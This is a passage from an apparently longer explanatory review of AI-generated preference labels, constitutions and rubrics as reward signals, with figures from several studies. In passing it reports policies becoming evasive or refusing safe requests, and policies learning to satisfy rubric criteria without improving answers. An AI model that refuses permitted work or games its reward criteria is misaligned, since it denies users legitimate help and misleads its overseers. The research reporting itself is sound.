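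This shows that non-random errors can also do much less harm than random ones, unlike the errors of the earlier judge that rewarded a confident tone. The evidence that OPT-125M is a better labeller than people is weaker. Across five further splits of the data, the average scores were 4.81 and 4.67, a difference that could be due to chance. Reward models and GPT-4 judged all the policies, so any preference they share with OPT-125M would raise the scores of policies trained on its labels, whether or not those policies were better.

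### Comparisons since 2024

Repeating the original experiment with current models would require labels from a prompted language model, a matching set of human labels, and people to rate the trained policies. No such study from 2025 or 2026 has been found. One may exist, and AI companies may have run unpublished ones, but recent overviews still rely on the early work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, cites it for the claim that RLAIF can be competitive "in some settings". Liu and colleagues cite it as evidence on summaries and dialogue, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) attributes the favourable results to "initial studies".

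The closest recent test is in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026). Its labels come from a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, rather than from a prompted judge. The researchers trained policies on these labels and on 50,000 original labels from Anthropic's dialogue data, then had people compare the answers. People preferred the policy trained on the probe's labels when the training method was IPO, a relative of DPO. With DPO itself, they preferred the policy trained on the original labels, though the probe's labels still gave clearly better results than random ones. Whether AI labels match human labels may therefore depend on the training method as well as the labels, although this human evaluation was small. The researchers estimate that covering all their experiments would have taken about 20,000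 human judgements, which helps explain why such tests are rare.

Other recent work measures only how often AI labels agree with people. In *TaP* (2025), a study of automatically generated preference data, human annotators agreed with each other on nearly 80 per cent of 300 sampled items. They agreed with language models about as often, and 90 per cent of the time in the best case. The language models agreed with each other more than 90 per cent of the time, so a second model's vote adds less independent information than a second person's would.

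Unanimous votes can still help separate easy pairs from hard ones. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a paper on grammar correction, used three language-model votes to label each pair and kept only the unanimous labels. Where four human annotators reached a consensus, unanimous labels matched it 77.4 per cent of the time, while labels from split votes matched it 57.9 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing. The test had only 100 pairs, and the annotators reached no consensus on some of them, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

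A prompted judge also tends to agree with users less often than a model trained on the preferences in question. On the Chatbot Arena votes in PPE, GPT-4o agreed with users 67.7 per cent of the time, while an 8-billion-parameter reward model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* reached 70.6 per cent. That reward model learned from a mixture of human and AI labels, so the result favours training on preferences but does not show which kind of label accounts for the advantage.

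Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, found a similar gap with a single base model, Llama 3.1 8B. When prompted to judge held-out pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset, the model scored 67.75 per cent if it reasoned before choosing and 52.25 per cent if it didn't. Reward models trained on that dataset scored around 73 to 74 per cent. But UltraFeedback's preferences come from an automatic process, so this experiment compares one model's judgements with another's and doesn't measure how well either reflects human preferences.

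### When the substitution has worked

In the published comparison with human raters, AI labels matched human labels on short summaries and helpful dialogue. Most of these answers could be judged without specialist knowledge or long investigation. The language model acting as judge compared the same pairs as the human labellers, saw each pair in both orders, and was much larger than the policies being trained. Those policies were small even by 2023 standards, and training penalised them for drifting from their starting point.

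High agreement with human labels was apparently not essential. The judge agreed with them 78 per cent of the time on summaries but only 69 per cent on helpful dialogue, yet policies trained on its labels matched those trained on human labels in both tasks. It probably mattered more that the judge's mistakes gave the policy no easy way to earn reward with answers that raters disliked. A more capable policy, or one trained for longer, might have found one.

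The raters also looked for much the same qualities as the people whose labels trained the RLHF policy. A factual error that both the judge and ordinary readers overlooked would not have lost either policy any votes. The tie is therefore good evidence that training on AI labels can produce answers people like, on tasks where people can recognize a good answer.

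## Labels guided by written principles

Anthropic's Constitutional AI adds a written principle to the judge model's prompt. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used this method to train an assistant to avoid harm without any human labels for harmfulness. Their constitution was a list of 16 principles, which they chose ad hoc for research.

### How Constitutional AI works

The method starts with an assistant trained with RLHF to be helpful but not to be harmless. The team gave it about 183,000 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. The team asked the same model to criticise its answer using a written principle, then rewrite it. In the rewritten answer, the assistant calls the hacking an invasion of privacy and advises against it. The team repeated this four times per prompt, drawing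 a principle at random each time, and fine-tuned a pretrained model to imitate the rewritten answers along with ordinary helpful ones. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated. For large models, asking for a rewrite without a criticism worked almost as well.

Preference labeling starts only after this step. The newly trained policy writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and the judge compares them using one principle, again drawn at random. One of the principles is to pick the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. The judge's probabilities for the two answers become the label, much as in the later Google experiments.

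The judge was normally a pretrained model with no preference training. In a variant, a helpful RLHF model reasoned before choosing. Its reasoning pushed the label probabilities close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on those labels learned to give extreme answers. The team therefore limited every probability to between 0.4 and 0.6, which keeps the score gaps small.

Anthropic trained the reward model, which it calls a preference model, on 182,831 of these AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. About 43 per cent of the training data was human preference data, so the reward model as a whole doesn't reach even Level 1. Bai and colleagues expected that they could also train for helpfulness without human labels, but they left that for later work.

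### How crowdworkers rated the result

Crowdworkers talked to the finished models and chose between two answers at each turn. They made 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness and 10,274 for helpfulness across 24 versions of the models. They judged the constitutional policies significantly more harmless than the policy trained on human labels for both harmlessness and helpfulness, and only slightly less helpful.

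However, the raters' instructions had changed since the human training labels were collected. The earlier crowdworkers had judged only harmlessness, so they often rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". In the new test, raters were told that if two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that explained its objection. The human-trained policy lost votes for evasiveness that its training labels had encouraged. Fresh human labels under the new instructions might have closed the gap, but the team didn't collect any.

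The experiment is therefore better evidence that principles are easy to change than that the judge recognises harm better than people do. On 438 difficult comparisons written by the researchers, judges with up to 52 billion parameters were approaching the performance of reward models trained on human labels but had not matched it. Being able to change the principles easily was also useful when over-trained policies began telling hostile users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The team reworded some principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve, though the team judged this only informally.

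### One broad principle or many specific ones

The number of principles had little effect on how harmless the rewritten answers were, although using all 16 principles for the comparisons made the reward model more robust. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested whether the single idea of doing what is best for humanity could replace rules about particular faults. They phrased this idea in nine ways, for example by asking which answer was less of a threat to humanity. For comparison, they wrote four principles for each of five traits, including stated desires for power and self-preservation.

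To isolate the effect of the principles, Kundu and colleagues trained two reward models on the same questions and answers, one with a broad principle and the other with specific principles. The broad-principle model came close to the other on some traits. It did worse at discouraging an AI's insistence on its own identity, preferring the harmless answer nearly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They suggest that this trait is less closely connected to the good of humanity. The broad principle also seemed to work well on these traits only when the reward model had 175 billion parameters.

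Another reward model learned from 97,706 comparisons made under the broad principle, with no human preference labels and a wider range of questions. The team tested it on 500 pairs where four crowdworkers had all agreed which answer was less harmful. It picked that answer more often than a reward model trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness did. But unanimous pairs are probably easier than average, and the human-trained model had also learned to reward helpfulness, which can conflict with avoiding harm.

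The same reward model was less successful at training a policy. After about 250 steps the policy became evasive, and crowdworkers found it less and less helpful. The team then added an equal number of human comparisons for helpfulness to the reward model's training data. Crowdworkers rated the resulting policy as helpful as one trained with the usual constitution, and nearly as harmless. The helpfulness labels may not have had to come from people. When the team used the broad principle, it never asked the judge which answer was more helpful, and it didn't try AI labels for helpfulness separately. In the study by Lee and colleagues, AI labels for helpfulness did as well as human ones.

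### Rules for when and how to refuse

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, criticise principles such as "choose the response that is less harmful" because they leave so much to the judge's discretion. The OpenAI team wanted to control which requests a model refuses and how it phrases the refusal. They broke their policy into short statements that are true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The rules then define which combinations are ideal, acceptable or unacceptable.

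These probabilities, $\phi_i$, adjust the score from an ordinary reward model:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i.$$

The team fitted the weights $w_i$ on synthetic answers whose order followed from the rules. For a better answer $a$ and a worse answer $b$, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(b) - R_{\text{total}}(a)\big),$$

which reaches zero once $a$ leads by at least one point. Suppose the ordinary reward model gives a plain refusal 0.3 and a judgmental one 0.4. If the judgmental refusal has a 0.9 probability of containing judgmental language, and the weight on that statement is −1.5, its score drops to −0.95. The plain refusal now leads by 1.25, so the weights need no further change for this pair.

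Researchers marked by hand whether each statement was true for 518 answers, and used these labels to improve the judge's prompts. The labels don't compare answers, so they count as human labels for choosing settings. But $R_{\text{helpful}}$ came from human comparisons of helpfulness. When the team dropped it for safety-related prompts, the policy refused slightly more safe requests.

For the human baseline, annotators who knew the policy well rated four answers to each safety prompt. Researchers on the team then judged the finished policies without knowing which was which:

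| Training for safety | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only human helpfulness data | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it gives equal weight to refusing a safe request and producing disallowed content. Even the policy with no safety training has a higher F1 score than the one trained on human safety labels. A developer who cares most about preventing unsafe answers would choose the human labels instead. The human-trained policy also did better on three automatic checks of 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, passing about 99 per cent of the time, compared with 95 to 96 per cent for rule-based rewards.

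The first human-trained policy refused every safe request in the test set because only a third of the safe prompts in its training data included a refusal marked as a bad answer. The team added more such refusals by hand, and the table shows the corrected version. Rule-based rewards avoid this problem because the judge checks each new answer during training and can penalise unnecessary refusals. Their advantage over the human labels may therefore come more from covering more answers than from better judgement.

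### Fitting a reward to a full constitution

Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn it into 329 criteria, such as whether an answer overstates certainty or gives excessively harsh feedback. The criteria are the same for every prompt. The researchers used 89 of them, mostly those that distinguished between answers in their experiments.

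They tested three open-weight models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model scored answers on the 89 criteria. It then read the full constitution, picked the best answer to a prompt, picked the best of those remaining, and continued until it had ranked them all. The reward is a weighted sum of the criterion scores, $r(x,y) = \beta^{\mathsf T}\phi(x,y)$. The team chose the weights $\beta$ that made the rankings most probable under the Plackett–Luce model:

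$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_n \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{n-1} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{n} e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

With two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry model. With three answers that score 2, 1 and 0, the top one has a 0.67 chance of being picked first, and the middle one then has a 0.73 chance of beating the last. The probability of the full ranking is the product, 0.49.

The researchers compared the resulting rewards with five reward models trained on preference data, including three from Skywork-Reward-V2. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two models put the answers in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. On requests where helpfulness and safety conflict, the rewards fitted to Gemma's and Qwen's rankings agreed with the five models about as closely as those models agreed with each other. In a version where weights couldn't be positive for undesirable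 behaviour or negative for desirable behaviour, the correlations were 0.69 to 0.91 for Gemma and Qwen, and 0.37 to 0.50 for GPT-OSS. Agreement was also lower on the tests of flattery, discrimination and politics.

The high correlations are encouraging but don't establish a match with human judgement. The researchers measured them on the same answers they had used to fit the weights. Those answers also ranged from refusals to harmful instructions, which probably made them easier to rank. The Skywork models learned partly from AI labels, and no people rated the policies. Gaebler and colleagues caution that closer agreement isn't always better, since models trained on preference data can reward flattery.

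### Readable principles, hidden interpretations

The main argument for principles is that people can read them. Bai and colleagues point out that nobody can summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of preference labels, even when a developer publishes them. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) likewise says that one of the main differences between constitutional AI and RLHF is that constitutional AI uses a document people can understand. Anyone can object to a sentence in a constitution, and some projects have asked the public to help write one.

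The objection is that the principle's meaning depends on how the judge interprets it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) warns that a model will interpret "good for humanity" through its training data, which may favour some perspectives in ways that are hard to detect before release. Kundu and colleagues call this a "potentially huge problem" with their own method, and expect the interpretation to vary with language and era. Training on a principle also doesn't guarantee that the policy will follow it. *C3AI*, an early 2025 study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, said that no one had yet investigated how closely models follow specific principles.

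Gaebler and colleagues gave three models Claude's constitution, which discourages flattery, and fitted a reward to each model's rankings of answers. The reward fitted to Gemma's rankings contradicted the constitution by giving flattery a positive weight. The weight was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Each model ranked its own set of answers, and the criteria overlap, so the exact weights may be unreliable.

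Principles can also conflict. Constitutional AI gives the judge one principle at a time and the reward model none, so the reward model learns an average. If the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.9 under one principle and 0.2 under another, and each comes up equally often, the average is 0.55. This slightly favours A, although nobody decided that A should be preferred. Gaebler and colleagues could set the balance between principles directly. When they raised the weight on helpfulness, the policies became both more helpful and more harmful, and the constitution doesn't specify how much weight helpfulness should get.

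This limits what outsiders can learn from a developer's published principles. OpenAI also publishes principles for its models in the Model Spec, which has a version dated August 2026. Documents like these describe how a company wants its models to behave, but a reward also requires a judge, a set of prompts and a way to settle conflicts. Gaebler and colleagues had to supply all of these themselves, so their results don't show how Anthropic rewards Claude.

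Their method does make some of the judge's choices visible. Once they saw the positive weight on flattery, they replaced it with a penalty, and the policies' ratings of a text then depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. Separate criteria can also keep a bias out of the reward. When the team altered preference labels to favour gender stereotypes in job recommendations, ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the policies. The reward based on criteria passed on little of it, because its discrimination criterion measures whether gender changes the recommendation and so can't favour the stereotype.

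The judge still has to score every criterion, but people can check its answers to narrow questions more easily than to broad ones. Mu and colleagues tested their judges on 518 hand-labelled examples, and the largest was right 93.6 per cent of the time and the smallest 43.8 per cent. There is no comparable way to check whether a judge has correctly assessed what is good for humanity. But specific rules are harder to write for tasks such as judging an essay, and Mu and colleagues suggest using human preference labels for qualities like overall coherence.

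## Rubrics as the reward

Rules can be more specific when they are written for a single prompt. A rubric for a question about a medical dose can name the dose, which no general principle can do. The judge then checks answers against the rubric, so nobody has to label pairs of answers. But someone still has to write the rubric, and the choice of writer can affect the result more than the choice of judge.

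### How a rubric becomes a score

Each criterion has a weight $w_j$. The judge decides whether the answer meets the criterion, and $c_j(x,y)$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, combine the marks for $k$ criteria into one score:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}.$$

Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1, so a prompt with twenty criteria doesn't produce larger rewards than one with seven. If the only criterion is that the final answer matches a stored solution, the formula reduces to the automatic check that developers use for mathematics.

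One example from the paper is the question of how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram patient whose blood has become dangerously acidic. The table uses four of the rubric's seven criteria to score two invented answers. Answer A correctly calculates the full deficit, 780 milliequivalents (mEq), and recommends giving all of it. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but shows no calculation.

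| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the standard formula for the deficit | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains that a partial correction is safer at first | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the steps that lead to 780 mEq | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Score** | 17 | 8/17 = 0.47 | 9/17 = 0.53 |

Answer B wins only narrowly, even though the reference answer the rubric is based on warns that correcting the whole deficit quickly could cause harm. If the third criterion had a weight of 2 instead of 4, Answer A would win by 0.53 to 0.47, because in a weighted sum, points for correct arithmetic can offset the points lost for a dangerous dose.

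The alternative is to give the judge the whole rubric and ask for a single score from 1 to 10. The judge could then give Answer A a 2 because of the dose, no matter how good its arithmetic is. This saves the developer from choosing numerical weights, but it hides how the judge balanced the criteria. With separate marks, a developer can trace a low score to the criteria the answer missed.

### Training a policy on rubrics

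Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested both versions on about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science rubrics, both using reference answers. The rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average, and the models labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The model being trained, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini scored them.

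Giving the judge the whole rubric worked best overall. The resulting policy scored up to 31 per cent higher on HealthBench than one trained on the same judge's ratings without a rubric. HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the gain was up to 7 per cent. Both figures are relative. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics for individual prompts.

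In a smaller experiment, the team trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others:

| What the judge had when scoring answers | Policy's HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Neither a rubric nor a reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

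A reference answer or a rubric alone added about eight percentage points, and a rubric based on a reference answer added twelve. If an expert wrote the reference answer, the extra gain still depends on human work. A better rubric writer can recover part of the difference. Rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers led to a score of 34.2 per cent.

The one-point lead over human rubrics doesn't show that models write better criteria than people. In another of the team's experiments, rubrics that o3-mini wrote from reference answers led to a score of 37.2 per cent, so results vary by about a point. Removing the importance labels in that experiment gave 38.8 per cent, which suggests that the labels added little.

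None of these comparisons includes a reward model trained on human preferences, so the study shows that a rubric can improve on a judge's unaided rating, but not that it can match human comparisons. HealthBench also scores answers by rubric, which may favour policies trained with rubrics, though this can't explain the smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond.

### Rubrics against preference-trained reward models

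*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (2025) makes the stronger claim in its title. The researchers generate a checklist for each instruction and score each answer against it separately. They use the scores to form pairs of chosen and rejected answers, and train the policy on these pairs with DPO.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, tested rubrics against reward models on the same benchmarks. Their system, developed at Alibaba, writes new criteria for every pair of answers. The judge first lists how the two answers differ, then writes weighted criteria about those differences. For each criterion it gives a mark $v_k$, from −2 if the first answer is much worse to 2 if it is much better. Ordinary code then computes the result:

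$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Suppose the first answer is slightly more complete than the second, scoring 1 at weight 3, but much less accurate, scoring −2 at weight 5. The weighted average is $(3 - 10)/8 = -0.875$, so the second answer wins. To choose and weight criteria, the judge follows a written guideline, which the team calls a meta-rubric.

The table compares the system with two reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. The PPE column covers only votes on Chinese conversations.

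| System | RewardBench 2 | PPE votes | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrics, Qwen3-235B judge | 90.7 | 82.3 | 93.0 | 91.6 | 89.4 |
| Skywork, built on Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 79.6 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 84.3 |
| Rubrics, Qwen3-8B judge | 75.1 | 73.5 | 92.4 | 89.5 | 82.6 |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 76.4 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 77.6 |

The large judge beats the best Skywork model on every benchmark, but it has about thirty times as many parameters. The last two rows are a fairer comparison because both systems use Qwen3-8B. The judge with rubrics wins easily on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, whose labels reflect correctness, but the model trained on 26 million preference pairs is better at predicting the votes of Chatbot Arena users. That model also wins on RewardBench 2, mainly because the small judge is poor at checking precise instructions.

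The rubric system also depends on human preference labels. The team tuned the meta-rubric on about 2,000 human-labelled pairs, keeping the edits that most improved agreement with the labels. The system still qualifies for Level 1 because these labels only helped to choose a setting, but without them it would have scored below the best Skywork model on the Chinese votes. The large judge's accuracy on those votes was 82.3 per cent with the tuned meta-rubric and 74.6 per cent with the original expert-written guideline, against 79.6 per cent for the best Skywork model.

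Jia and colleagues also trained the same policy twice, once against a conventional reward model and once against their rubrics. The rubric-trained policy averaged 71.3 on five public tests, and the other averaged 68.4. Nearly three quarters of that gain came from one test, JudgeMark-v2, where the rubric-trained policy scored 54.4 and the other scored 43.8. The rubric-trained policy did slightly worse on EQ-Bench. The method also takes a lot of computing power. The judge ran on 128 graphics processors, and scoring answers took up 45 per cent of each training step.

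### Who writes the criteria

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the source of a rubric matters, using 1,147 pairs of answers from existing preference datasets. Annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers. Two people worked on each rubric separately, and a senior reviewer combined their versions. The same judges then chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the human rubric.

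| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 27.1 percentage points lower with its own rubrics than with human ones. The paper calls this a 27% gap, but the relative improvement from using the human rubrics is 47%. Across the seven judges, the gap ranged from 22.1 to 28.3 points. Stronger judges did not consistently have smaller gaps, which suggests they could apply good criteria but had trouble thinking of them.

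More computation didn't help the models write better rubrics. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0 to 46.8 per cent when it used 32 sampled rubrics instead of four, and repeated revision made little difference. Adding human criteria did help. Gemini-3-Flash improved from 75.4 per cent with two human criteria to 85.3 per cent with eight, compared with 58.0 per cent with the full rubric it had written itself.

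For example, the models missed that a user who asked "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" had not given an interest rate. The human-written rubric requires an answer to ask for the rate. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic under whatever rate the answer assumes, so it passes an answer that invents a rate of 3 per cent and fails one that asks for the rate.

Zhang and colleagues compared rubrics written by five automatic methods with human rubrics. The methods recovered only 26 to 54 per cent of the human criteria, and between 54 and 76 per cent of the criteria the methods produced matched nothing in the human rubrics. Zhang and colleagues call these hallucinations, but some may be reasonable requirements that the annotators left out.

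The gap is probably smaller on ordinary prompts, because the team deliberately kept difficult pairs, including many where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. That is why DeepSeek-v3.2, without a rubric, did worse than guessing. In the HealthBench experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, policies trained on human rubrics scored only 2.8 points higher than those trained on rubrics a model wrote without reference answers. That measure is different, but the result suggests that a rubric can miss many fine distinctions and still improve a fairly weak policy.

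### Improving rubrics without preference labels

A criterion that almost every answer meets can't separate good answers from mediocre ones. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with recursive rubric decomposition. A language model drafts criteria after reading the prompt and eight sample answers. If more than two of the answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. For example, it might split "explains the treatment" into "gives the dose" and "says when to stop".

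The method then removes criteria that favour answers from a weak model, Llama3-8B, over answers from GPT-4o. This takes the place of human labels, on the assumption that the stronger model's answers are better. It also removes criteria that largely repeat others. The reason is visible in an upper limit that the team derives for the chance of a wrong verdict:

$$P(\text{wrong}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{(w^{\mathsf T}\mu)^2}{w^{\mathsf T}\Sigma w}\right).$$

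$\mu$ measures how strongly each criterion favours the better answer, and $\Sigma$ gives the size of the criteria's errors and how correlated they are. A larger fraction means a lower limit. Suppose two equally weighted criteria each have a strength of 0.3 and an error variance of 1. If their errors are independent, the fraction is 0.18. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, it is 0.095, barely more than the 0.09 from one criterion. The team therefore adjusts the weights for correlation, which it can estimate from unlabelled answers.

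With GPT-4o as the judge, accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 55.6 per cent without a rubric to 73.3 per cent. On 10,200 Chatbot Arena votes from PPE, it rose from 67.1 to 73.7 per cent. Simple rubrics that GPT-4o wrote from the prompt alone cut accuracy to 42.9 per cent on JudgeBench and 55.2 per cent on the votes.

The result on the votes compares well with those of human-trained reward models. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, for example, reached 70.6 per cent on the full set. The two sets are probably about equally difficult, because GPT-4o without a rubric scored almost the same on both. A rubric made without new preference labels can apparently predict people's choices as well as a reward model trained on preference labels. GPT-4o's own training probably included human preferences, though, so this is still a Level 1 result.

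*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison between stronger and weaker models. A language model drafts five rubrics, and the method keeps the one whose criteria best separate the two models' answers. Two further steps look for gaps in that rubric. In one, the drafting model writes a deliberately poor answer, a separate reviewer lists its faults, and the drafting model adds criteria for any the rubric missed. In another, the drafting model writes an answer that meets every criterion, and the reviewer looks for anything still missing. A final step removes misleading criteria.

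The team ranked answers from eight models twice, once with these rubrics and once with expert rubrics. Across four benchmarks, the two rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.428, compared with 0.393 for recursive decomposition. In a training experiment on HealthBench, a policy trained with Rubricon's rubrics scored 4.5 per cent higher than one trained with rubrics from recursive decomposition. A correlation of 0.428 still leaves a lot of disagreement with experts, and on two of the four benchmarks the method also used expert reasoning or example answers. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the finished rubrics.

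### Learning rubrics from human preferences

The method that comes closest to human rubrics on RubricBench learns from human comparisons. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, used 36,591 examples from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people had chosen between answers. They showed a language model the preferred and rejected answers and asked for criteria that distinguish them. These went into a shared bank of about 1,000 criteria. For a new prompt, a small neural network selects six criteria before the judge sees the answers. The judge compares the answers on each criterion, and the method adds up the results:

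$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, w_i\, z_i.$$

The value $z_i$ is positive if the first answer does better on criterion $i$. The factor $\alpha_i(x)$ reflects how relevant the criterion is to the prompt, and $w_i$ reflects its general importance. Training adjusts both so that $F$ is positive when people preferred the first answer. The main loss is $\log(1+e^{-F})$, which is the Bradley–Terry loss with $F$ in place of the difference between two scores. In effect, this is a reward model trained on human comparisons, with readable criteria as its inputs.

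With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the method scored 82.8 per cent on RubricBench, compared with 83.1 per cent for human rubrics and 59.0 per cent for the judge's own rubrics. Giving the six selected criteria equal weights reduced accuracy to 64.3 per cent, which suggests that much of the improvement depended on weights learned from human choices. In the HealthBench experiment, by contrast, importance labels from a language model made little difference.

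The close match may partly reflect the choice of test, because RubricBench also takes pairs from HelpSteer3. Sun and colleagues removed training examples whose text overlapped with the test, but the remaining examples may still reflect the same preferences. The method also scored lower than human rubrics on safety, at 83.8 per cent against 92.5, and the team didn't use it to train a policy.

On three ordinary reward-model benchmarks, the learned rubrics had little effect. The judge averaged 87.0 per cent without rubrics and 87.2 per cent with the learned ones, while a Skywork reward model reached 90.3 per cent. When the judge wrote its own rubrics, its average fell to 78.5 per cent. Asking a model to write criteria before judging can therefore make its reward less accurate on easy pairs as well as hard ones.

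*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also uses human comparisons, but to train a model that writes a new rubric for each request. The requests are for long reports that AI systems compile from many sources. Sixteen experts compared 5,651 pairs of reports, with three experts judging each pair. The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it mainly when its rubric gave the experts' preferred report the higher score.

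The resulting rubrics picked the preferred report in 65.7 per cent of the pairs kept out of training. GPT-5's rubrics did so in 60.8 per cent, and a general rubric written by people did so in 48.8 per cent, no better than guessing. The experts agreed with each other 71.4 per cent of the time. A good predictor can exceed that rate, though Lv and colleagues treat it as a practical ceiling.

A research system that the team trained with the learned rubrics scored 49.3 on a report-writing test graded by language models, compared with 43.4 for a system trained with GPT-5's rubrics. The team didn't include an ordinary reward model trained on the same expert choices in this comparison, so the results don't show whether turning the choices into rubrics was worth the extra step.

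The next table compares these methods on RubricBench. The figures for Tkachenko and colleagues and for Lv and colleagues come from the Rubricon study, which used a different judge and counted only pairs whose scores differed clearly. The rubric writer from Lv and colleagues was also tested on material other than the research reports it was trained on.

| Source of the rubric | Human preference labels used to make it | Accuracy |
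|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | None | 59.0% |
| Recursive decomposition, by Shen and colleagues | None | 57.6% |
| Rubricon, by Tkachenko and colleagues | None | 59.8% |
| Trained rubric writer, by Lv and colleagues | 5,651 pairs, including those for testing | 52.9% |
| Learned bank, by Sun and colleagues | 36,591 pairs | 82.8% |
| People, writing for each prompt | None, but people write every rubric | 83.1% |

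The two methods designed to avoid preference labels did no better on these hard pairs than a judge that wrote its own rubric. Preference labels didn't guarantee success either, at least when the task differed from the training task.

### Preferences that a rubric misses

Rubrics are a good replacement for human comparisons when someone can list the requirements before seeing any answers. For example, a medical answer needs a safe dose, a summary may have a word limit, and a request with missing information calls for a clarifying question. For requirements like these, a rubric can be more reliable than a quick human choice, because the judge has to check each one even when the worse answer is longer or more polished. But the policy may learn to satisfy the listed criteria without improving the answer.

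Taste and tone are harder to put in a rubric. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no criteria may not capture quality in creative writing. In the study of research reports, experts agreed most about law (0.503) and least about the arts (0.348), on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. When readers want different things from an arts report, a single rubric can't satisfy them all.

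A rubric can also fail to settle which answer is better. In one RubricBench example, two answers about hydration met every criterion in the human rubric. The judge then picked one because it fitted "healthy hydration practices" better, which was not a criterion in the rubric. In other cases, judges found that an answer failed an essential requirement but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better. Such errors help explain why accuracy levels off at about 85 per cent even with human rubrics.

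People also leave out trade-offs when they write criteria. Sun and colleagues describe a user who asked for a polite email saying that they have no partners yet and will follow up later. One answer was a short paragraph that said just that. The other was twice as long and added language practice sessions that the user hadn't mentioned. The human-written rubric rewarded complete information and favoured the longer email, but the person who compared the two had chosen the shorter one.

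## Pairs with a known order, and rewards read from the model itself

Comparisons, constitutions and rubrics all rely on a judge model to assess answers. A developer can avoid that step by deliberately making one answer worse. For example, if a program changes "a red fence" to "a blue fence" in an accurate caption, the original is known to be better without anyone comparing them. A more ambitious idea is that a language model has already learned a usable reward from ordinary text, and that developers only need a way to extract it.

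### Training a judge on deliberately worse answers

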